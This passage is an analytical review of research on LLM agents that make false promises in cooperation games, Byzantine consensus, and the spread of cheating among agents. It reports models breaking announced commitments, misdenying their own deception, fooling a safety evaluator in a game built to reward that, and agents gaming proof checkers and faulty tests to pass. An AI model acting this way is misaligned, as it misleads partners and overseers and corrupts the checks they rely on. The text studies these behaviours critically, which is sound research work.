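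The prompt also encouraged defection. It set the model's goal as to "maximize your final payout", and its request for the model's "actual action" may suggest that the action could differ from the announcement. It included no statement that keeping promises mattered. In the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, a model that follows the payout instruction literally will always defect, whatever it has announced. The results show that most of these models follow such an instruction even when that means breaking a promise, which is a narrower finding than a general tendency to deceive.

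GPT-5.1 used the five-point scale described earlier to grade the awareness shown in the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In about half of the cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. About 40% of Qwen3-235B's reasoning received one of the two highest grades, explicit or strategic awareness, compared with 3% of GPT-5-mini's. Although their written reasoning differed, both models broke every promise to cooperate in the table above.

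The grades are hard to interpret because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and a model can leave out anything it does not need to justify its choice. A high grade is also weak evidence of an intention to exploit others. In one case with the highest grade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had announced two fish and took none because the others might catch more than they had said. In another, it explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The experimenters had made that announcement, so the model gave a motive for something it had not done.

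### Promises that the agents wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, published in July 2026, Shi and colleagues had agents play each of the six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, wrote its own announcement of the action it would take, and then acted. Five copies of the same model played each game, and the researchers repeated every game 20 times, which gives 1,000 announcements per model in each game.

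The table shows the percentage of announcements that the agents broke. The premeditation rate, in brackets, is the percentage of broken announcements that differed from the agent's private plan when the agent made them.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
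| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in the weakest-link game but broke 61.9% of them in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama-4-Maverick broke between 10% and 99% of its announcements, depending on the game.

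Of the three groups with the highest rates of broken promises, only the GPT agents in the diner's dilemma were falsely signalling cooperation. They promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each got a payoff of 2.00. The Llama agents in the same game promised to order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99. In El Farol, the Llama agents said they would go to the bar but stayed at home, so they averaged almost exactly 0, although two of them could have gone each round and earned 10.

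A false promise in the diner's dilemma can be very profitable if the others keep theirs. When all five diners order the cheap dish, which is worth 5 to each of them, the bill is 10 and each pays 2, leaving a net payoff of 3. If one of them breaks the promise and orders the expensive dish, which is worth 10, the bill rises to 16 and everyone pays 3.2. The diner who broke the promise then nets 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, a gain of 3.8, while the others each net 5 − 3.2 = 1.8, a combined loss of 4.8.

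All five GPT agents ordered the expensive dish in every round, so they never got 6.8. They kept promising one another that they would order the cheap dish, but evidently did not believe each other. They rated one another's trustworthiness at an average of 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is close to a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and recipients ignore them.

Premeditation rates were high in the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, where the most profitable action does not depend on what the other players do. They were lower in several cases where that action does depend on the other players. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, GPT had planned only 4% of its broken announcements. These rates are based on plans that the agents wrote on request, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

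### How the announcements changed over ten rounds

All three models broke nearly all their announcements at the start of the public goods game, but they behaved quite differently after that. If agents give an average of c tokens, their average payoff is 5 − c + 1.5c, or 5 + 0.5c, so we can work out their average contribution from their average payoff.

| Model | Announcements broken, first round | Announcements broken, last round | Average tokens given, first round | Average tokens given, last round |
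|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

In the first round, every Claude agent promised tokens but none gave any. By the last round, the Claude agents mostly kept their word and gave about two of their five tokens. The GPT agents became just as honest by no longer promising anything, so a count of broken promises alone would show the same improvement in both groups. The Llama agents gave less and less and kept breaking about nine in ten announcements.

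Claude became more honest in the diner's dilemma too, without becoming more cooperative. All the agents promised the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. They broke only 6% of their announcements in the second round and between 12% and 28% in later rounds, but they kept ordering the expensive dish almost every time.

A false promise can also hurt the agents that make it. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none of them did. Every agent got −5, the worst possible payoff, in all 20 repetitions. Each agent may have been counting on the others to volunteer.

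In the weakest-link game, the Claude agents all promised the highest effort, made it, and earned 5 each, the most that the whole group can earn. This fits the theory of credible promises, because an agent that makes little effort in this game gains nothing when the others make more, and so has no reason to deceive them into doing so. The students in Clark and colleagues' study also kept nearly all their agreements in a stag hunt with the same feature. The GPT agents had the same incentives as the Claude agents, but they kept 85% of their announcements and earned an average of only 0.62.

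### Groups that mix different models

When Shi and colleagues mixed models in the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent earned far less than its partners, averaging 0.82 a round among four GPT agents and 0.02 among four Claude agents. The researchers attribute these gaps to how the models interpret announcements. In their view, Llama treats an announcement of the cheap dish as a commitment and orders the cheap dish in response, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others, averaging 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that hearing more announcements only led Llama to believe more false promises.

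We can test this explanation against the payoffs. When the other four order the expensive dish, Llama gets 2 if it does the same and −1.8 if it orders the cheap one. To average 0.02, it must have ordered the cheap dish in about 52% of rounds. Its Claude partners would then average 2.62, which is exactly what they got. By the same calculation, Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds in the GPT groups, and this rate also gives the correct payoff for the GPT agents.

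The Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements. Since they ordered the expensive dish, they must have announced it most of the time. The GPT agents broke 79% of theirs, so they mostly promised the cheap dish. If Llama had been following its partners' announcements, it would have ordered the cheap dish more often with the GPT agents than with the Claude agents, but it did so less often. Its orders matched its partners' announcements only about half the time in both groups.

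Llama's own habits seem to explain more of its losses among the Claude agents than misplaced trust does. It broke 55% of its announcements there, and it appears to have announced the expensive dish in about 80% of rounds. Llama also announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one in all-Llama groups, where everyone did well, but the same behaviour led to heavy losses among Claude agents that ordered the expensive dish and usually said so. Misplaced trust may still have played a part, particularly among the GPT agents, which made false promises most of the time.

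Llama did not lose in every mixed group, either. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that partners' announcements reliably put Llama at a disadvantage.

One agent can also earn far more than the others without harming them. In El Farol, a lone Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 7.40 a round, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents also stayed at home when they played only with each other, so Claude took a place at the bar that they would have left empty. In the diner's dilemma, however, a lone Claude agent that announced first averaged 5.99, while the four Llama agents averaged 1.95, about 1 less than they earned when they played only with each other.

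The trust scores do not show who was cooperating either. Claude and GPT agents came to trust one another much more once they announced their defections openly, while the Llama groups, which cooperated almost perfectly in the diner's dilemma, gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07. The scale ran from an agent that "will definitely defect/lie" to one that "reliably follows through", so it had no suitable score for an agent that lies but cooperates, or for one that defects honestly.

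### With and without instructions to deceive

None of the agents in these two studies were told to deceive. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave agents that instruction, the agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents. The 84% includes cases in which an agent passed off a deliberate defection as an accident.

The neutral agents' instructions also told them to maximize their payoff, so that goal alone does not lead a model to make false promises. They often defected, but they seldom promised to cooperate before defecting. GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the diner's dilemma, which could be due to the model, the game or the prompt wording. No experiment described here varies these one at a time.

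*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) studied how incentives affect unprompted deception in 18 models, most of them now old. In the basic version of the experiment, a model chose one of two actions and wrote a message in its own words to another player, who then chose. The game was matching pennies, in which one player wins what the other loses, so a model could gain by sending a false message.

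The researchers then tested versions of the game that gave the models no reason to lie. In one, the other player had already chosen, so the message could no longer affect anything. In another, every payoff was zero. A third was a stag hunt, where both players can get their best result together. Each model played each version 144 times.

Every model misstated its action in at least some versions, and the models generally did so more often when a false message could help them. Models with better scores on reasoning tests tended to misstate their actions more often. This correlation covers only a small number of models, but it suggests that models send some false messages because they have worked out that a false message would help them. Matching pennies represents false cooperation poorly, however, because the players' interests are opposed and the receiver has no reason to expect help.

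In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) compared the same models with and without instructions to deceive. In one game, an agent called Maya advises a tourist, Alex, who wants authentic Hawaiian food. Maya knows that one restaurant is authentic and that the other is overpriced but will pay her a 20% commission. This makes her a biased sender, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

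When the prompt told Maya to put commissions first and to lie if Alex had doubts, most of the four models nearly always got Alex to choose the restaurant that paid her. GPT-4o was less successful in some versions of the test. This shows that the models can deceive another model, but the test was easy because Alex had no other source of information and his prompt said he expected to book a restaurant Maya suggested.

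Without that instruction, Maya's goal was to balance her business needs with her client's satisfaction, and the models differed widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended the restaurant with the commission in 85% of consultations when Alex fully trusted Maya and both could see their past meetings. When Alex trusted her less, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 recommended it in no more than half of consultations. When the models made the dishonest recommendation, they succeeded at least 95% of the time.

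In Pham's other game, one model evaluates another for safety and decides whether to approve its deployment. All four models chose to deceive the evaluator in every trial, even without an instruction to do so. But the prompt for this supposedly neutral condition told the model that it was misaligned, that it valued its own deployment over human welfare, and that it was good at manipulation. It also set out the following points:

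| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model confesses | 5 | 0 |
| Model deceives | 15 | −10 |

If the evaluator approves a deceptive model with probability p, deceiving earns 15p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 25p − 10. When p is above 60%, this is more than the 5 points for a confession that the evaluator is certain to accept. Three of the four models fooled the evaluator every time, so deceiving was by far the better way to earn points. The 100% rate shows that the models will play a deceptive character when the description and the rewards both favor deception. It is weak evidence of what they would do in an ordinary safety test. Pham ran only 20 to 40 trials for each model.

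The models' own accounts of what they had done were unreliable. After consultations in which the instructions told Maya to deceive, Pham asked the models whether they had tried to mislead the other player. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always answered no, but when asked whether it had thought of techniques to deceive Alex, it answered yes in at least 87% of cases.

### False declarations in a game of war and resources

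Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied a larger group of twenty agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, in a more complex setting. Each agent managed some industry and an army, and could attack a neighbour to seize its industry. Industry and armies gradually used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. Each turn, the agents declared whether they would attack in the next turn, and whom. The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did.

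Without any mention of lying in the prompt, 44% of the declarations turned out to be false. When the prompt said that lying was allowed, the rate rose to 65%. There were three kinds:

- **Bluff:** the agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out.
- **Diversion:** the agent named one target and attacked another.
- **Backstab:** the agent promised peace and then attacked.

Backstabs made up only 0.4% to 2% of declarations, and permission to lie hardly affected them. Permission mainly increased diversions, which doubled from 17% of declarations to 34%. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the agents preferred evasion and misdirection to outright betrayal.

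This conclusion probably understates how often the agents feigned peace. An agent can attack only one neighbour in a turn, so announcing an attack on one gives the others reason to feel safe. If it then strikes one of them instead, the diversion misleads the victim much as a broken promise of peace would. The 2% figure for backstabs is also a share of all declarations. Promises of peace may have been rare, so the agents could have broken far more than 2% of them.

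However, some of the false declarations counted in the 44% must have been changes of plan rather than lies, because the agents declared their intentions a full turn ahead and could lose troops or see their target grow stronger in the meantime. The researchers did not collect the agents' private plans, which would have helped separate the two. The rise to 65% when agents had permission to lie is better evidence of deliberate lying, because that permission should not make the next turn harder to predict.

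The declarations had mixed effects even though so many were false. The biosphere ran out in 7% of runs with declarations and 40% of runs without them. But declarations also lowered the average agent's chance of surviving from 65% to 35% and slightly increased the number of attacks. Among runs with declarations, those where the prompt allowed lying had more attacks and also more survivors. When the researchers told the agents how much of the biosphere was left, the rate of false declarations stayed between 65% and 70%, but bluffs became more common and diversions less common.

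## How one false cooperator affects a whole group

A false promise between two agents harms one victim, but in a larger group it can harm everyone, because agents that have seen one lie may stop believing honest messages too. How much the group loses depends on how much messages had been helping it and on how many members must cooperate for the joint task to succeed.

### What messages do without a planted deceiver

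In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had pairs of small open models play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent its partner one sentence before acting. Agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

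With messages, mutual cooperation rose from 56% to 83% of rounds in the stag hunt and from 42% to 72% in the prisoner's dilemma. The average payoff in the stag hunt rose from 3.38 to 4.37 out of a possible 5.

Of the four models, Qwen and Granite account for most of the drop in switching. Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their action after every round, often in step with their partner. Messages largely ended this pattern. Switching fell by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and prompt wording, and less steady in five, all of which had prompts that described the game as a social or team interaction.

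Some of the steadying effect did not require a meaningful message. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with different text in the prompt, the partner's real message cut expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and a few unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", cut it by 7.4. But when the prompt presented the same unrelated sentences as a message from the partner, expected switching rose by 8.2 points, apparently because the partner seemed to be talking nonsense.

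Larger groups can gain even more from communication. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different models played a stag hunt together. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast a single word.

### How doubt grows with the size of the group

Later researchers tested this result with a four-player stag hunt. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player who hunts stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts hare.

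Suppose a player thinks that each of the other three will hunt stag with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that all three will do so is p³, so hunting stag is worth 10p³ on average. That is more than 3 only if p³ is above 0.3, which requires p to be above 67%. In a group of n players, the condition is

pⁿ⁻¹ > 0.3.

With ten players, each has to be 87% sure that each of the others will cooperate, and with a hundred players, 99% sure. A small doubt about each member can therefore be enough to stop a large group from cooperating. If there is a 5% chance that any given member will defect, hunting stag is worthwhile only in groups of 24 or fewer.

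This calculation assumes that the players' choices are independent. If they all run on the same model, they may well all make the same choice. A player then needs only a 30% chance that they will all cooperate, however many there are.

Most joint tasks are less demanding than this stag hunt. Some succeed if a majority cooperates, and others go better the more members cooperate. The table shows how sure a player has to be that each other member will cooperate, in all three cases, before cooperating is worthwhile. A player who opts out always gets 3. In the last column, a cooperator gets 10 multiplied by the share of the group that cooperates.

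| Players | Everyone must cooperate | A majority must cooperate | Payoff depends on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 36% | 7% |
| 10 | 87% | 42% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 47% | 29% |

As groups grow, the required confidence approaches 100% if everyone is needed, 50% if a majority is enough, and 30% if only the average matters. When everyone is needed, an agent that is certain to defect makes the task impossible. When only the average matters, it lowers each cooperator's payoff from 10 to 7.5 in a group of four, and from 10 to 9.9 in a group of a hundred.

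But when a task needs everyone, members also lose a motive to shirk. In many tasks, members who do nothing still share the benefit, as when a few animals defend a territory for the whole group, so a member can shirk if it expects enough others to do the work. When everyone is needed, nobody can shirk and still share in the success. This may help explain why *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, a study of tasks that succeed once enough members cooperate, found that high thresholds favor cooperation. A high threshold still makes the group more vulnerable to a member that defects anyway.

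Large groups can also lose cooperation without a planted deceiver. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated how strategies written by three recent models would spread through a population. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate in all three games, and payoffs collapsed. Groups of four stayed more cooperative in two of the games.

### One false cooperator among four hunters

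*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added a false cooperator to the four-player stag hunt. In computer science, a Byzantine agent is a member of a system that may behave arbitrarily. The false cooperator was a simple script that broadcast "stag" in every round and then hunted hare. In each game, it replaced one of four models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek), chosen at random. Each game lasted five rounds, and the agents could see every earlier message, action and payoff. There were 20 games in each condition.

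The table shows how often the other agents hunted stag.

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false cooperator | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One that defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

All four agents hunted stag together in 77% of rounds without a false cooperator, and in none when the group included one that always defected. The payoff rule guarantees this zero because the stag hunt needs all four players. An agent that openly announced "hare" would have had the same effect on the group's success rate.

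The lie itself halved the honest agents' payoffs. They could have earned 3 a round by hunting hare if they had known what the script would do, but they hunted stag half the time and averaged 1.5.

The false cooperator gained nothing from its false promise, because the payoff for hunting hare is 3 whether or not the others believe the promise. A self-interested agent would have done better to keep its word, because nearly all the others were ready to hunt stag in the first round. The script therefore resembles a saboteur or a faulty program more than an agent that exploits trust for profit.

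After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted hare for the rest of the game in all 32 cases where the researchers could observe their response. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 cases and Llama in 3 of 13. El Mir and colleagues call Mixtral and DeepSeek "defection-prone" and Qwen and Llama "cooperation-persistent". The defection-prone models averaged 2.42 a round and the cooperation-persistent ones 0.45.

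Because one partner always defected, no collective response could have made the stag hunt succeed, and the honest agents' best response was to hunt hare. The researchers describe these agents as detecting the betrayal within a round but failing to adapt collectively. However, Mixtral and DeepSeek adapted well. In one game, Mixtral noted in round 2 that a player had promised stag and hunted hare, and concluded that it should take the safe 3 points.

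The persistent models also probably took little notice of the betrayal. Across all the experiments, Qwen and Llama mentioned betrayal in only 16% to 21% of their written explanations, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet. After four failed hunts, one Qwen agent acknowledged that a player had kept hunting hare, but it reasoned that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players" and hunted stag again.

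El Mir and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative may make them easy to exploit. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify the cause, because the models differ in size and training as well as in how cooperative they are.

A model's type can also vary between groups. In groups of four that included GPT-4o, it switched permanently to hunting hare in all 27 cases, so it counted as defection-prone. In groups of five and six it did so in only 10 of 27 cases, so it counted as persistent. Claude Sonnet switched in all 17 cases in groups of four and in 8 of 14 in groups of six. The researchers enlarged the groups by adding other models, so the change could be due to the number of players or to which models were playing. In 12 of the 27 cases in groups of four, GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had broken a promise, so some of its defections were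 not reactions to betrayal.

### A deceiver that sometimes keeps its word

In another condition, the scripted agent still promised stag every time but hunted it half the time. All four players then hunted stag together in 12% of rounds. The deceiver averaged 2.64 a round and the honest agents 2.37, which El Mir and colleagues describe as an 11% advantage for the deceiver. But the margins of error are 0.80 and 0.73, so the difference of 0.27 could easily be due to chance. The deceiver would have earned more by hunting hare every time, which guarantees 3 a round.

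Here the honest agents lost more through their own caution than through the deceiver's defections. If all three had kept hunting stag, the hunt would have succeeded half the time, giving them an average of 5 a round. But none of them could bring this about alone. For each, stag was worth more than hare's 3 only if there was more than a 60% chance that both other honest agents would hunt it too. By the third round they were hunting stag only about half the time, so hare had become the better choice.

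In this game, cooperation is still worth preserving when one agent keeps only half its promises, provided the others can stay confident in one another. Honest agents might stay confident if they could tell which member had defected and agree to keep cooperating anyway, but such an agreement is hard to reach with a single broadcast word.

### Telling agents about hidden messages

El Mir and colleagues also ran games with no false cooperator in which agents could see only some of the messages. In a ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' messages. In a star, a central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. In half of these conditions, the prompt mentioned the restriction. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

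| What agents could see | Prompt described visibility | Prompt did not |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that cooperation collapses because agents start to reason about what they cannot see, and that the missing messages themselves matter little. The ring results support the second point, since agents that saw only part of the conversation cooperated perfectly as long as nobody mentioned that their view was partial.

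The first half is less certain because the two sets of prompts differed in other ways. Prompts that described the restriction also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could make an agent more cautious. The prompts that left out the restriction also left out the number of players. Wording seems to matter even when nothing is hidden, since agents that could see every message cooperated 70% of the time with one set of prompts and 100% with the other.

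Honest agents in a star network hunted stag 24% of the time without a false cooperator, 13% with one at the centre and 28% with one at the edge. El Mir and colleagues infer that restricted visibility and deception make each other worse, but a deceiver at the edge did no visible extra harm. One at the centre probably did, because the others could see only its messages.

### Exhausting a shared resource

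The stag hunt fails as soon as one member defects, but a shared resource such as a fishery can survive some overuse, which gives the others time to respond. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of four LLM agents that shared a resource for up to 12 rounds. In each round, the agents discussed how much to take and then chose privately.

The researchers made one agent uncooperative in one of six ways. It could take as much as possible, make false promises, threaten the others, punish overuse, grab resources before anyone else, or take too much for fear that resources would run out. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote five plans for each behaviour, removed those that broke the rules, and picked the best by criteria that included profit, persuasiveness and how hard the plan would be to detect. The model then revised the plan after every round.

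The table shows how many rounds the resource in the fishery lasted on average across all six behaviours, and the share of runs in which it lasted all 12.

| Model | Rounds, all cooperative | Rounds, one uncooperative | Full 12 rounds, all cooperative | Full 12 rounds, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% | 0% |
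| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that cooperative agents kept the resource perfectly stable, but only the two GPT models did so. Mistral 7B agents used up the resource in the first round, whether or not the group had an uncooperative member. With the GPT models, a single uncooperative agent at least halved the time the resource lasted.

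Most of this damage did not come from false signals. The greedy agent was instructed to be openly selfish, and one of its plans began with the message "Going all in from the start." The agent that made threats announced how much it would take and warned the others not to object. Of the six behaviours, only strategic deception clearly fits the definition of a false signal, because that agent promised restraint while planning to take more.

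In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, the resource lasted longer with the deceptive agent than with any other uncooperative agent except the one that punished overuse. This makes sense, because an agent that wants others to keep believing it has to limit how much it takes, while an openly greedy agent does not. Slower damage may be just as harmful, since it gives the others less warning. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that defences based on language models detected some kinds of uncooperative behaviour but largely missed others.

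An agent can still gain by destroying the resource. In the cooperative GPT groups, each agent collected 120 units over 12 rounds. The greedy agent planned to take 25 units a round until the resource ran out in round 7, for a total of 145. If the plan worked, the agent would collect 25 units more than it would by cooperating, and the others would lose the second half of their harvest. As in the public goods game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied, the others cannot withhold the shared benefit from the agent that exploits it.

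### Agreeing on a decision despite traitors

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the standard account of how a group of machines can reach agreement even if some of them send false messages. In its example, a commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. The commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

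If one of them is a traitor, three generals cannot guarantee that loyal lieutenants will obey a loyal commander and also act together under a disloyal one. Suppose a lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims to have received "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and sent "retreat" to the other lieutenant, that lieutenant must retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

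With four generals and at most one traitor, each of the three lieutenants is supposed to tell the other two what order he received and then follow the majority. If the commander is loyal and sends "attack", each loyal lieutenant has at least two reports of "attack" out of three, so he attacks. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and share the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

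Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs more than 3f members to withstand f traitors, so a group of four generals can withstand one traitor, and a group of 100 can withstand 33. The limit disappears if the generals can add unforgeable signatures to their messages. A lieutenant then cannot lie about what the commander said, and a commander who signs two different orders can be identified as a traitor.

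This kind of protection, known as Byzantine fault tolerance, does not help the stag hunters, even though their group of four is large enough to tolerate one traitor. The false cooperator tells everyone the same thing, so if the hunters followed the generals' procedure, they would all correctly agree that it had said "stag", but it would still hunt hare. Signing the message would prove who made the promise but would not ensure that the promise was kept.

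The procedure works when the group needs a common decision and the loyal members can carry it out by themselves. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice can be very bad. In the stag hunt, a traitor does more harm by not joining the hunt than by how it votes.

### How well language models reach agreement

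The generals' procedure assumes that loyal members follow it exactly, but LLM agents often do not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. They could send messages for up to 50 rounds, and the game ended early if two-thirds of them voted to stop.

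Even with no traitors, only 41.6% of groups reached a valid agreement. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. It was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, and 15.8% for the smaller one.

Berdoz and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B agents reached agreement less often when warned that there might be traitors, even when there were none. The agents succeeded in 59.1% of games with the warning and 75.4% when the prompt did not mention traitors. Adding even one traitor to a group of eight honest agents greatly reduced the success rate. The traitors mostly kept the group from agreeing on any number before time ran out, and rarely got it to agree on a bad one.

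A simple rule can prevent much of this damage. Anand and Pappas (*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 2026) gave 15 honest agents a similar task and added traitors that tried to pull them towards opposite ends of the range. The agents ran on a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B. By the generals' rule, a suitable procedure can guarantee that 15 honest agents agree despite up to seven traitors. Left to themselves, the agents agreed in only 1 of 10 games with two traitors and 3 of 10 with four.

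The researchers then filtered the proposals before each honest agent saw them, removing as many from the top and from the bottom as there were traitors. If eight honest agents propose 20 and two traitors propose 1 and 49, dropping two values from each end leaves only 20s. With this filter, the groups agreed in all 10 games in both conditions. It also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of traitors, which is useful because a real group would rarely know how many it had.

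The filter raised the success rate from 60% to 100% even with no traitors, so part of its benefit seems to come from simplifying the task for a weak model. Anand and Pappas also note that a cleverer traitor could stay within the range of honest proposals and escape the filter. The method suits tasks where a group needs a typical value, such as a shared cost estimate. It has no obvious use against false promises to cooperate, since an agent making one gives the same answer as everyone else.

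### When others copy the defector

In the stag hunt, honest agents stopped cooperating to protect themselves. Bad behaviour can also spread through imitation, as two experiments from 2026 show for cheating on automated tests. Teammates can see what the cheating agent did to pass the test, and the cheat becomes more common as more agents learn how it works. A false promise, by contrast, has to deceive the partner, so it usually stops working once others recognise it.

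The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The system automatically added every proof that passed its checks to a library they could all read. The agents had honestly solved 37 of the conjectures when one agent discovered how to make the checker accept a proof of something trivial. Other agents found the false proofs in the library and worked out the method. Within half an hour, the group had "solved" the remaining 34.

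About 9% of the agents cheated readily, 5% cheated after first refusing, 24% objected or warned others, and 62% never noticed. One agent that at first refused had seen others cheat without consequences and decided that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Each problem went to whoever submitted a proof first, so the cheaters gained at the others' expense. Some agents studied the false proofs believing they were real, which is the closest this case comes to a false signal of cooperation.

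*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on what makes cheating spread between agents, most of them with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to work around the tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

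Agents apparently copied the cheat both because the record seemed to permit it and because the record showed them a method that worked. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters. But most agents copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. When an AI reviewer decided what to accept, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

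In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

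Vaid tested how far one cheater's influence could reach in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. However, when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

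Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. With one cheater in a team's record and no label on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid suggests that the objectors in the DeepMind experiment failed to stop the cheating partly because they spoke up after the checker had accepted the false proofs.

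## Telling deception from error

When a partner breaks a promise, the agent that relied on it often sees only the result. The partner may have lied, but it may also have misunderstood the task or lost access to a tool it needed. How strongly the agent should suspect deception depends on how often honest partners also fail.

### How much a broken promise reveals

Suppose 10% of partners are deceivers. Honest partners fail to keep 10% of their promises, and deceivers break 50% of theirs. If 1,000 partners each make one promise, 50 of the 100 deceivers break it, and so do 90 of the 900 honest partners. Deceivers therefore account for 50 of the 140 broken promises, or 36%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

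probability of a deceiver = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36%.

The receiver can then start from 36% when it judges the next promise. A second broken promise raises the probability to 74%, and a third raises it to 93%.

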